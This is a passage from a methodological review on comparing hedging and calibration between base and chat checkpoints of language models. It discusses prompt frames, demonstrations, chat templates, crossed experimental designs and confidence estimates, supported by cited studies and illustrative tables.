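The researcher should therefore use several frames with different authors, such as a forum reply, an interview and an encyclopaedia entry, and report the hedging rate for each. The frames should avoid describing the author as a helpful AI assistant. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models such as Llama may have been trained on the outputs of other language models, so such a frame could make the model imitate the tone of another company's chat model.

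Lin and colleagues found that a simple frame, with Markdown headings marking where the answer begins and ends, reliably got responses from base checkpoints without any demonstrations. The responses were less helpful, scoring 3.05 out of 5 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 3.32 with plain demonstrations and 4.22 with URIAL. They also noted that a base checkpoint can answer fluently after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". Such openings are risky in a study of hedging because they take the place where "I think" would normally go.

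The decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token, can matter as much as the frame. Zhao and colleagues found that the base checkpoint of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL, when the software always chose the highest-ranked token and applied a repetition penalty of 1.15. With more random sampling, the base checkpoint did much worse, while the chat checkpoint was hardly affected. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, including those in the prompt in common software. If the demonstrations contain hedges, the penalty would make the same hedges less likely in the answer. It is safer to switch the penalty off and use the same settings for both checkpoints.

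### Multiple choice and set phrases

Multiple-choice questions need no demonstrations, because the researcher can read off the probabilities that the checkpoint assigns to the letters A to D. They are useful for measuring accuracy and confidence, but not hedging in words, because the answer is a single letter and any uncertainty appears only in the probabilities.

Adding an option such as "Unknown" does not solve this, because how often a model chooses it evidently depends on the task as well as on what the model can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions that models had already answered without it. The models then chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average because they often chose it on questions they had previously answered correctly. The same change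 had little effect on multiple-choice questions in science and medicine.

Asking the model to choose among fixed phrases comes closer to hedging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a prompt that shows a model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase is paired with a probability range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". With a base model, the researcher could compare the probabilities it assigns to the ten phrases instead of waiting for it to write one.

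The result is a form of verbalized confidence. It shows which phrase the checkpoint favours when it has to pick one, but it may be a poor guide to how often the checkpoint would hedge unasked. Some phrases may also win because they are common in ordinary text. *Calibrate Before Use* calls this common token bias and proposes measuring such biases with an input that has no content. Here, the researcher would replace the question and answer with a placeholder and see which phrases the checkpoint still favours.

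### How the prompt changes answers and confidence

Hedges in a prompt affect the accuracy of the answer as well as its tone. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues (2023) placed one of 50 phrases directly after "A:" and let the model complete the sentence. On TriviaQA, the base model davinci was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% without any phrase. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy was 47% with hedges and 40% with strengtheners.

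Davinci also spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer after a hedge than after a strengthener. GPT-3's accuracy was 63% when demonstrations taught it to put the phrase before the answer, as in "I think it's Paris", and 80% when the phrase came after, as in "Paris. I think". A prompt with more hedged demonstrations may therefore change the model's answers and its internal confidence, so the researcher should record both at every setting.

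Even plain demonstrations affect calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of demonstrations given to the base model LLaMA 30B. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A lower ECE means better calibration. The table gives the results for SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and Commonsense QA, where the model wrote out its reasoning first.

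| Demonstrations | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE | Commonsense QA accuracy | Commonsense QA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 0.356 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.589 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.644 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.653 | 0.289 |

On SST-2, calibration got worse with one demonstration and recovered by eight, but on Commonsense QA it got worse and did not recover. Fine-tuned variants of LLaMA were more accurate but less calibrated than their base models, averaged over prompts with 0 to 8 demonstrations.

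*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also found no consistent benefit. Demonstrations clearly lowered ECE on only two of seven classification datasets. This study deserves less weight here because its main model, Flan-T5-large, was already instruction-tuned, and because some of the reported values are hard to interpret. For example, it reports an ECE of about 0.9 on SST-2 with an accuracy of 95%. An error that large is impossible if the two possible labels share all the probability, because the favoured label must then have at least 0.5.

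More recent chat models show a similar inconsistency when they state their confidence as a number. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Three demonstrations slightly improved the scores of all three models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but made all three worse on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score, for example, rose from 0.246 to 0.272.

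Irrelevant material in the prompt can also change a model's confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same partly finished reasoning higher, on average, with additional material in the context than in the baseline. Adding demonstrations to only one checkpoint's prompt could therefore change its confidence even if the demonstrations contained no hedges.

### Controls for a comparison

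The following steps do not remove the influence of the prompt, but they make it measurable.

1. Give both checkpoints the same demonstrations, word for word, even if the chat checkpoint does not need them. An additional chat arm without demonstrations can serve for the as-used contrast. How the demonstrations fit into a chat template is a separate choice.

2. Write two versions of each example answer that differ only in the hedge, such as "It is George Eliot" and "I think it is George Eliot". Use several different hedges, because a checkpoint that sees only "I think" may copy that phrase and nothing else.

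3. Vary the hedged share over 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. With four demonstrations, these shares correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hedged answers. The result is a curve for each checkpoint, showing how its hedging rate responds to the prompt.

4. Shuffle the hedges across the demonstrations, so that they have no systematic connection with difficulty or position. Four demonstrations allow 16 patterns in total: one each for 0% and 100%, four each for 25% and 75%, and six for 50%. If the researcher runs them all, each question is hedged as often as any other at a given share. The order of the questions should also vary, so that the same question does not always come last.

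5. Repeat everything with several sets of questions, all different from the test questions. Lin and colleagues found that three other examples gave URIAL almost the same overall score, 4.64 instead of 4.63, but that score measures quality and says little about hedging. Each set should contain varied questions. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on SST-2, eight different examples gave an accuracy of 0.954, while two ways of repeating a single example gave 0.820 and 0.607.

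6. Fix the stopping rule before looking at any output, so that the count excludes hedges in any further questions and answers that the base checkpoint writes. Stopping at the first line break would achieve this, but might also remove a second paragraph in which the chat checkpoint adds its caveats. A better rule is to stop at the marker that opens a new question, here "Question:", or at a generous length limit, and to report how many answers reached the limit.

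7. Fix the rule for non-answers too, and apply it to both checkpoints. A response that names an answer counts as an answer, however strongly it hedges. "I'm not sure, but I think it is Canberra" is a hedged answer, and "I'm not sure" is a non-answer. Text that ignores the question needs a category of its own.

Existing tools for finding non-answers define them differently. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) lists strings that count as non-answers, including "Unknown", "IDK" and "N/A". A list like this is easy to reproduce but misses other wordings. The judging prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025) is more flexible, but it gives "I am not sure" as an example of abstention and counts other expressions of high uncertainty. A judge that follows it could classify a strongly hedged answer as a non-answer, which would remove responses that a study of hedging needs.

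The way non-answers are counted can change the hedging rate considerably. Suppose a checkpoint gives 18 hedged answers, 70 plain answers and 12 responses of "I don't know". Its hedging rate is 18/88, or 20%, among the questions it answered, and 18% among all questions. If the non-answers count as hedges, the rate is 30%. Reporting the three counts lets readers calculate any of these rates. Prompting for uncertainty also makes non-answers more common. In the experiments by Yona and colleagues, the share of non-answers was 1% with the standard prompt, 10% with an instruction to hedge and 8% with "Uncertainty+".

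### When the hedging curves cross

The next two tables use made-up figures to show why a single hedged share is not enough. Suppose both checkpoints answer the same questions with the same four demonstrations, and the researcher averages over several sets of demonstrations and all the patterns of hedges.

| Demonstrations with a hedge | Base answers with a hedge | Chat answers with a hedge | Chat minus base |
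|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 14% | +11 points |
| 25% | 18% | 22% | +4 points |
| 50% | 41% | 33% | −8 points |
| 75% | 66% | 43% | −23 points |
| 100% | 88% | 52% | −36 points |

Post-training seems to have made the model more cautious when the demonstrations are plain, but less cautious when half of them are hedged, as in "Uncertainty+". If the rates change evenly between these settings, a researcher who hedged about 33% of the demonstrations would find no difference between the base and chat models.

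In this example, whether post-training made the model hedge more depends on which settings the researcher includes, even after averaging. The mean difference is −10.4 points over all five settings but +7.5 over the first two. A more robust finding is that post-training made hedging less dependent on the demonstrations. The base checkpoint's hedging rate rises by 85 points from one end of the table to the other, while the chat checkpoint's rises by only 38.

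The same data can show whether hedges appear in the right places. Suppose both checkpoints have low internal confidence on half of the questions and high confidence on the other half. The researcher keeps the hedged share at 50% and compares hedges placed at random with hedges placed on the low-confidence questions.

| Demonstrations | Checkpoint | Hedging rate at low confidence | Hedging rate at high confidence | Difference |
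|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled hedges | Base | 45% | 37% | 8 points |
| Shuffled hedges | Chat | 43% | 23% | 20 points |
| Matched hedges | Base | 60% | 22% | 38 points |
| Matched hedges | Chat | 51% | 15% | 36 points |

With matched hedges, the two checkpoints look almost equally good at hedging when they are unsure, but the chat checkpoint does clearly better with shuffled hedges. Matching the hedges adds 30 points to the base checkpoint's difference and 16 to the chat checkpoint's, which suggests that the base checkpoint relies more on cues in the prompt for when to hedge.

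Shuffled hedges can also introduce bias. Demonstrations that hedge at random may teach a checkpoint that hedging is unrelated to difficulty, and this may affect the base checkpoint more because it copies the prompt more closely. Its 8-point difference could then understate the connection between hedging and difficulty that it would show without demonstrations. Document frames can help check this because they contain no example hedges. If the base checkpoint's difference stays small in several frames, the shuffled demonstrations are less likely to be the cause.

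## Separating the effect of the prompt format from the effect of the weights

The base checkpoint is usually run in plain text and the chat checkpoint in the chat template, so even with the same demonstrations, the two runs differ in both weights and prompt format. A crossed design separates these effects by running each checkpoint in both formats with the same questions and demonstrations.

### The four arms

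The hedging rates in this table are made up.

| | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| Chat checkpoint | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Effect of post-training | +15 points | +25 points | |

The base checkpoint in plain text is the starting point, and the chat checkpoint in its template is what users encounter. The other two arms are controls. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used all four in a task where models completed a decision at the end of a dialogue. It put the base model in the chat template to test whether the template alone could recover any of the aligned model's advantage, and put the aligned model in plain text to test it in a format its developers had not optimized it for.

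In the table, the template adds 5 points to the base checkpoint's hedging rate and 15 to the chat checkpoint's. The 10-point difference is the interaction, the amount by which the template's effect depends on the weights. The interaction is the same when calculated from the effect of the weights, which is 25 points with the template and 15 without it.

When the weights and the template interact, the share of the difference due to each depends on which the researcher changes first. The two natural arms differ by 30 points. If the researcher changes the weights first and then adds the template, each step contributes 15 points. If the template comes first, it contributes 5 points and the weights contribute 25. Post-training therefore accounts for either half or five sixths of the difference, and a report should give both figures.

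Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. A rise from 5% to 10% is 5 percentage points and a rise from 20% to 35% is 15, but the odds of a hedge increase by almost the same factor (2.1 and 2.2), so the template has nearly the same effect on both checkpoints on the odds scale. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more hedges users will see. Odds are often better for comparing checkpoints with very different starting rates, because a rate near zero has little room to change in points.

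### The base checkpoint inside a chat template

Results from running the base checkpoint with the chat format are hard to interpret. Chat markers are usually special tokens, single vocabulary entries that each stand for a whole marker. If a marker never appeared in pretraining, the base checkpoint has not learned what tends to follow it, and the comparison mostly measures how the checkpoint reacts to unfamiliar input. If the developer included conversations with the same markup late in pretraining, the base checkpoint may already treat the markers as the chat checkpoint does.

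Results so far vary on whether base models can give usable answers to chat-formatted prompts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given such prompts, so the researchers compared it in plain text. But in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran base checkpoints from four model families in the templates of their chat counterparts and got usable answers from nearly all of them. They asked multiple-choice questions and tested whether a user's suggestion could change a correct answer. With the template, the base checkpoints of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote the letter they had ranked highest in at least 99% of cases on MMLU. Mistral's wrote no recognisable letter in 9.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% in plain text.

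The different tasks may explain part of the contrast. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so ordinary text came between the last marker and the output. A checkpoint has much less guidance when it has to start a free-text answer directly after a marker. Even with the "Answer:" prefix, the OLMo 2 base checkpoint stopped answering with a letter when the conversation had a second user turn.

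The share of usable answers therefore matters especially in this arm. If most of the output is unusable, the arm has failed, and its hedging rate should not be used to calculate an interaction.

Role labels in ordinary words, such as "User:" and "Assistant:", offer a format between plain text and a chat template, without special tokens. Yao and colleagues tried these labels on the OLMo 2 base checkpoint. In plain text, a suggestion from the user had changed its answers more than one attributed to a professor. With the labels, the professor's suggestion had the larger effect. Presenting the output as an assistant's reply can evidently change a base checkpoint's behaviour on its own.

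Another option is to run both checkpoints without a template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which presents a method for tracing related models, found that leaving out the template improved the method's predictions by 1 to 3%. It argues that this makes comparisons between chat and base models fairer. In a study of hedging, omitting the template is the fixed-prompt contrast with a plain-text prompt.

### A three-arm study of calibration

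Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects for calibration, using three of the four arms. They tested six pairs of checkpoints: Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen3 at 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 at 4B and 27B. Each base checkpoint answered MMLU questions in plain text, and each chat checkpoint answered them in plain text and again in its template. The prompt ended with "Answer:" in every arm, and the researchers took the probability of each letter from A to D at that point as the model's confidence in that option.

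The table gives the expected calibration error. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the total rise that comes with the template.

| Pair | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0664 | 0.1176 | 0.1666 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0572 | 0.0796 | 0.1087 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0425 | 0.2395 | 0.2415 | 1% |
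| Qwen3 30B | 0.0397 | 0.1134 | 0.1373 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0619 | 0.3835 | 0.4214 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1028 | 0.2226 | 0.2453 | 16% |

On average, ECE rose by 13.1 percentage points with instruction tuning and by another 2.74 with the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template makes it worse. They found that instruction-tuned models were similarly worse calibrated when asked explicitly for their confidence.

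The average hides large differences between pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rises by 0.0512 with the change in weights and by 0.0490 with the template, so nearly half of the increase comes with the template. For Qwen3 4B, the rises are 0.1970 and 0.0020, so almost none of the increase comes with the template. The template's share is largest in the two Llama pairs, where the total rise is fairly small for each model's size. Gemma 3 4B has the largest total rise, so it has the most influence on the average.

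The template step also changes the instruction. The plain prompt begins "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the template version begins "Answer the following multiple-choice question". Some of the rise attributed to the template may be due to the new wording. Putting the plain prompt, word for word, inside the user's turn would have avoided this problem.

### What the missing arm could show

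Without the base checkpoint in the template, there is no way to calculate the interaction. For Llama 3.1 8B, let x be the unknown ECE in that arm. The template raises the chat checkpoint's ECE by 0.0490 and the base checkpoint's by x − 0.0664, so

interaction = 0.0490 − (x − 0.0664) = 0.1154 − x

If x is 0.1154, the template harms both checkpoints' calibration equally and there is no interaction. If x is 0.0664, the template doesn't affect the base checkpoint's calibration, and post-training accounts for the whole rise of 0.1002 when both checkpoints use the template. If x is 0.2000, the chat checkpoint is better calibrated than the base checkpoint when both use the template. All three values fit the published results, so the claim that nearly half of the rise comes with the template holds only when the researcher changes the weights first and then adds the template.

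Borrowing the missing number from another study would be risky. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also measured Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and reported an ECE of 0.5% for the base checkpoint and 5.9% for the instruction-tuned one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported 6.6% for the same base checkpoint. One likely reason for the difference is that they counted the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one. This 6-point difference is larger than the effect of the template in any of the six pairs.

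Yao and colleagues ran all four arms, but they measured how strongly a model favors its top answer rather than its calibration. Their measure is the log-probability of the top answer letter minus that of the runner-up, so each additional unit multiplies the odds between the two letters by about 2.7. The template moved the median difference by less than half a unit in most base checkpoints, but lowered it by up to 1.3 units in the Llama 3.1 base checkpoints.

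The chat checkpoints of Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were about as firm in plain text as in the template, so their extra firmness comes from the weights. Qwen2.5's chat checkpoints led their base checkpoints by roughly 7–10 units in plain text and 11–12 in the template, and Mistral's by 5–8 and 14–16. The template hardly moved the base checkpoints in these two families, so both show a clear interaction between weights and format. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5. The instruction-tuned versions matched a reference ranking better than the base versions in both formats, but the 3B and 7B versions had much larger margins with the template.

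The Llama results can be consistent with the rise in ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because "about as firm" allows for a change of up to 1.4 units. With only two plausible options, a change of that size could raise a probability from 0.80 to 0.94, which is easily enough to raise ECE by 5 points.

For free text, the closest evidence comes from *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), which used the same three arms on eight pairs of checkpoints. Maczan asked questions that invite a model to describe itself, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", and had another model classify the answers. The table gives the average share of answers in each category.

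| Kind of answer | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model" | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims to experience, such as "I feel" | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers increase at both steps, by 24 points and then 17. Claims to experience rise by 9.5 points with the change in weights and fall by 14 with the template. A comparison of the two natural arms would show only a small decrease, from 5.5% to 1%, because the two larger effects partly cancel.

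Maczan used only ten such questions, and self-reference was close to zero in answers to factual ones, so the percentages do not apply to hedges in factual answers. But he found that adding a direction to the activations of three chat checkpoints raised their disclaimers in plain text to at least the level seen with the template. This suggests that the template brings out a style already present in the chat checkpoint's weights. The base checkpoint may lack that style, in which case the template would affect it much less. Maczan did not test the base checkpoint with the template.

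### Demonstrations in one message or over several turns

In a chat template, the researcher can put all the demonstrations in one user message, followed by the test question, or write them as earlier turns of the conversation, with the example questions as user messages and the example answers as assistant messages.

If the whole prompt is in a single message, its text can be exactly the same as in the plain format, and only the markup around it changes. Spreading four demonstrations over turns changes several things at once. The prompt then contains five user turns, four finished assistant turns and one open assistant turn, and labels such as "Question:" may also have to be removed because the turn markers serve the same purpose.

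Spreading the demonstrations also presents the example answers as the model's own earlier replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how much such attribution matters. They showed each chat checkpoint a question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in that answer. They did this for all four options, so the answer in the assistant's turn was often one the model would not have chosen.

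Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Averaged over the six checkpoints on MMLU, the difference was:

- 0.158 when they measured the probability that the model would call the answer true
- 0.181 when the model gave a percentage
- 0.268 when it chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high"

The effect also appeared with mathematics problems, open-ended questions and GPT-5.2, for which the differences on MMLU were 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. Only one of the four options can be correct, so coherent confidences would add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged roughly 198 to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135 to 243% in the user's.

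Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model implicitly trusts an answer because it appears to have produced it. The prompts did not isolate attribution perfectly, because the opening instruction differed between versions, and requests for a percentage or a phrase referred to "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version. Either change could explain part of the result.

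The result concerns confidence in an answer, and nobody seems to have tested whether a chat checkpoint copies hedges more readily from its own apparent replies than from a user's message. This seems likely enough that researchers should not mix the two ways of arranging the demonstrations. For the crossed design, putting them all in one user message is the better default, because it keeps the text constant and gives the base checkpoint less unfamiliar markup. The researcher can then add an arm with the demonstrations spread over turns to check whether the chat checkpoint's hedging depends on the arrangement.

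If the plain prompt ends in "Answer:", the template version should open the assistant's turn with the same word. Otherwise, only the chat checkpoint can begin with a full sentence. Adding the word makes this arm less natural, so the as-used contrast needs a separate arm without it. Some templates also insert a default system message. Yao and colleagues used theirs without a system message, which removes another difference between the prompts.

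### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

An older study helps to explain why format and confidence are so easy to confuse. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, distinguished answer uncertainty, which is about the option to choose, from format uncertainty, which is about the form of the response. A model might reply to a multiple-choice question with a letter, for instance, or begin with "Let's think step by step". They write the probability of a response as a product:

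p(response | question) = p(response | format, question) × p(format | question)

Suppose a base checkpoint gives the four letters a combined probability of 0.20, of which B has 0.14. B's share of that total is 0.14/0.20, or 0.70. After five demonstrations, the letters might have a combined probability of 0.98 and B might have 0.686, which is still a share of 0.70. If B's raw probability is used as the measure of confidence, the model appears almost five times as confident, although its preference among the answers is the same.

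He and colleagues found this pattern in the first two generations of Llama. Without demonstrations, the base models gave the answer letters little probability and were underconfident. With five demonstrations, they answered in letters and were well calibrated. The aligned models, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, were overconfident either way. Demonstrations changed the format of their answers but had little effect on their calibration, except in prompts written as conversations, where their calibration changed but they remained overconfident.

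To find out why alignment makes models overconfident, one study fine-tuned Llama 7B on the simple task of picking the option that contained a given word. When the training rewarded only the format of the reply, calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model with demonstrations. When it rewarded the choice of letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU too, although the task was unrelated to MMLU's subjects. The study concluded that alignment causes overconfidence partly because it changes the model's uncertainty about the answer along with the format of its replies.

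Their account depends on a base model being well calibrated once it has settled on a format, which is not always true. As described earlier, LLaMA 30B became less calibrated on Commonsense QA when given demonstrations.

Hedging is partly a choice of format, since "I think it is Canberra" and "It is Canberra" give the same answer. A template could make the hedged form more likely without changing how the model divides probability among the cities. In each arm, the researcher should therefore record how often the model hedges and, separately, how it divides probability among the possible answers. If only the hedging rate changes with the template, the template has affected the form of the reply but not the model's uncertainty about the answer. The two are harder to separate in free text than with answer letters, because a hedge can also come after the answer.

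### Why each arm needs many wordings

Paraphrasing a question, like changing the prompt format, changes the model's input without changing what is being asked. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared how sensitive the 7B base and chat versions of Llama 2 are to paraphrase. They collected 12 answers to each question, spread over up to six paraphrases, and calculated the share of the variation in meaning that came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases, and so six answers to each, the share on TriviaQA was 34.0% for the base version and 38.0% for the chat version. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches, it was 25.5% and 32.1%. A model unaffected by wording would still score about 16.7%, because averages of six answers differ by chance.

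The chat version was more sensitive at every setting, but the gap was small. With six paraphrases, it was 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions. At that setting there were two answers per paraphrase, and chance would produce a share of about 50%, so the measure could not easily distinguish the models. The comparison also covers only one pair of 7B models from 2023, so it gives limited support for a general claim.

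The number of wordings can change the result of a comparison. Cox and colleagues measured how well the variation among answers separated right ones from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On TriviaQA, the base version scored 87.5 with one wording and 88.1 with six, while the chat version went from 79.2 to 83.6, so the gap between them shrank from 8.3 points to 4.5.

A rough calculation shows why more questions cannot make up for too few wordings. Suppose each wording shifts an arm's hedging rate by a random amount with standard deviation s. With J wordings, N answers in total and a hedging rate of p, the variance of the measured rate is approximately

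s²/J + p(1 − p)/N

Suppose a model expresses uncertainty in 20% of its answers (p = 0.2), and this rate varies between prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (s). With 1,000 answers (N) to a single wording, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 5.2 points, almost all of it from the choice of wording. Collecting 100,000 answers to that wording would only reduce it to about 5.0. Spreading the original 1,000 answers evenly over 10 wordings would reduce it to about 2.0.

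The interaction needs even more care because it combines four arms. If the arms' errors are independent and of similar size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of one arm, or about 10.3 points with one wording and 4.0 with ten. The 10-point interaction in the first table would be indistinguishable from noise with one wording but reasonably clear with ten.

Using the same wordings in all four arms can reduce the error further, because a wording that adds 3 points to every arm cancels out. Effects that occur only in the chat checkpoint do not cancel, and the greater sensitivity Cox and colleagues found suggests that some wordings will have such effects. Ten wordings per arm is a sensible minimum. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* used 14 besides its standard prompt, varying the framing, persona, format and structure. For a study of hedging, the wordings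 should differ in the instruction as well as the question, but none should mention certainty or doubt. The report should give the hedging rate for each wording, so readers can see whether the difference between the checkpoints depends on one or two wordings.

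## Measuring internal confidence on the same footing in both checkpoints

Post-training can change a model's internal confidence as well as its wording. A researcher therefore needs an estimate of confidence that means the same thing in both checkpoints, but none of the usual estimates is guaranteed to.

### How much confidence rises

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for seven pairs of base and chat checkpoints from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 42.4% in the base checkpoint to 39.8% in the chat checkpoint, while ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53. In the other six pairs, accuracy changed by at most 3 points, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66.

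We can roughly estimate each Gemma 3 12B checkpoint's average confidence from these figures. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the base checkpoint's average confidence was between about 0.40 and 0.44. If the chat checkpoint was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.398 + 0.53, or 0.93. That fits what Hu and colleagues found on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

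A shift of this size can change a faithfulness score without any change in wording. Suppose both Gemma checkpoints answered every question with a plain statement of decisiveness 1.0. The faithfulness of each answer would then equal its internal confidence, so the simple average over questions would be about 0.42 for the base checkpoint and 0.93 for the chat checkpoint. The chat checkpoint would look far more faithful only because its internal confidence was higher, even though many of its answers were wrong.

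The pattern is similar for open-ended questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on trivia and mathematics, with five demonstrations in every prompt. Base checkpoints received the demonstrations as plain text, while chat checkpoints received them in their own templates, with explicit instructions about the answer's format. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They counted the model as right if the largest group's answer was correct.

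Nearly all the base checkpoints were well calibrated when they answered straight away, whether in a short phrase or a full sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many chat checkpoints were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The prompt format changed along with the weights and may have contributed to the difference.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base result to pretraining. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Making those answers slightly less likely would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining should find this easy improvement if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not. Consistent with this explanation, in a series of models built on Mistral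 7B, the base and SFT checkpoints were better calibrated than the DPO checkpoint.

The explanation also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before answering, because the model can't reliably predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems, base checkpoints that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was lower than that accuracy. A comparison should therefore let both checkpoints reason or neither. The researcher also has to check the outputs, since some models, especially Qwen ones, wrote out their reasoning even when prompted for a single word.

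### The probability of an answer

For a multiple-choice question, the researcher can use the chosen letter's share of the total probability of all the letters, as described earlier.

Measuring confidence in free-text answers requires a list of candidate answers, and each candidate can have several wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If the base checkpoint divides its probability among all three and the chat checkpoint nearly always uses the last, that string's probability makes the chat checkpoint look more confident even when both are equally confident that the answer is Paris. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings removes most of this bias.

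The candidate list should also combine answers from both checkpoints. Suppose the base checkpoint gives Canberra a probability of 0.50, Melbourne 0.30 and Sydney 0.20, but the chat checkpoint never outputs Melbourne. A list drawn only from the chat checkpoint's answers would leave Melbourne out and, after renormalizing, raise the base checkpoint's confidence in Canberra from 0.50 to 0.71 (0.50/0.70).

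### Whole sequences and the length of the answer

Another estimate uses the probability of the entire response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Adding a token can never raise this product, so long answers look less confident. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, but this introduces a different bias.

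Suppose a base checkpoint answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.70. The chat checkpoint writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with a probability of 0.80 for "The", 0.70 for "Canberra" and 0.99 for each of the other four words, assuming each word is one token. Both checkpoints are equally sure of the city. The product of the chat checkpoint's word probabilities is 0.54, which makes it look less sure than the base checkpoint, but their geometric mean is 0.90, which makes it look much surer.

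*The Alignment Paradox* shows how much this matters. It scored answers to 22,267 factual questions with the geometric mean and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. The table gives those counts for two series of checkpoints, along with the average length of right and wrong answers and the entropy of the first token, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

| Checkpoint | Tokens in right / wrong answers | Confident wrong answers | First-token entropy |
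|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 3.0 / 3.2 | 186 | 3.15 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 9.6 / 12.5 | 13 | 1.98 |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 655 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 2.5 / 2.6 | 63 | 3.63 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 3.1 / 3.3 | 258 | 2.82 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 3.2 / 3.5 | 621 | 2.15 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 3.0 / 3.2 | 852 | 1.94 |

In the Mistral series, confident errors almost disappear after SFT when the threshold is a geometric mean of 0.95, probably because the SFT checkpoint writes sentences. An 11-token sentence reaches that threshold only if the product of its token probabilities is at least 0.57, and ordinary variation in words such as "official" pulls many sentences below that. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT checkpoint has slightly more confident errors than the base checkpoint (1,473 against 1,341).

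The Tülu 3 series is more informative because its answers are all short. The base checkpoint's answers are about 2.5 tokens long and the later ones 3.0 to 3.5, so the study overstates when it calls their length strictly controlled. Extra tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a name, raise the geometric mean, so length could explain part of the first increase. It can hardly explain the increase from 258 to 852 after SFT, because lengths barely change there.

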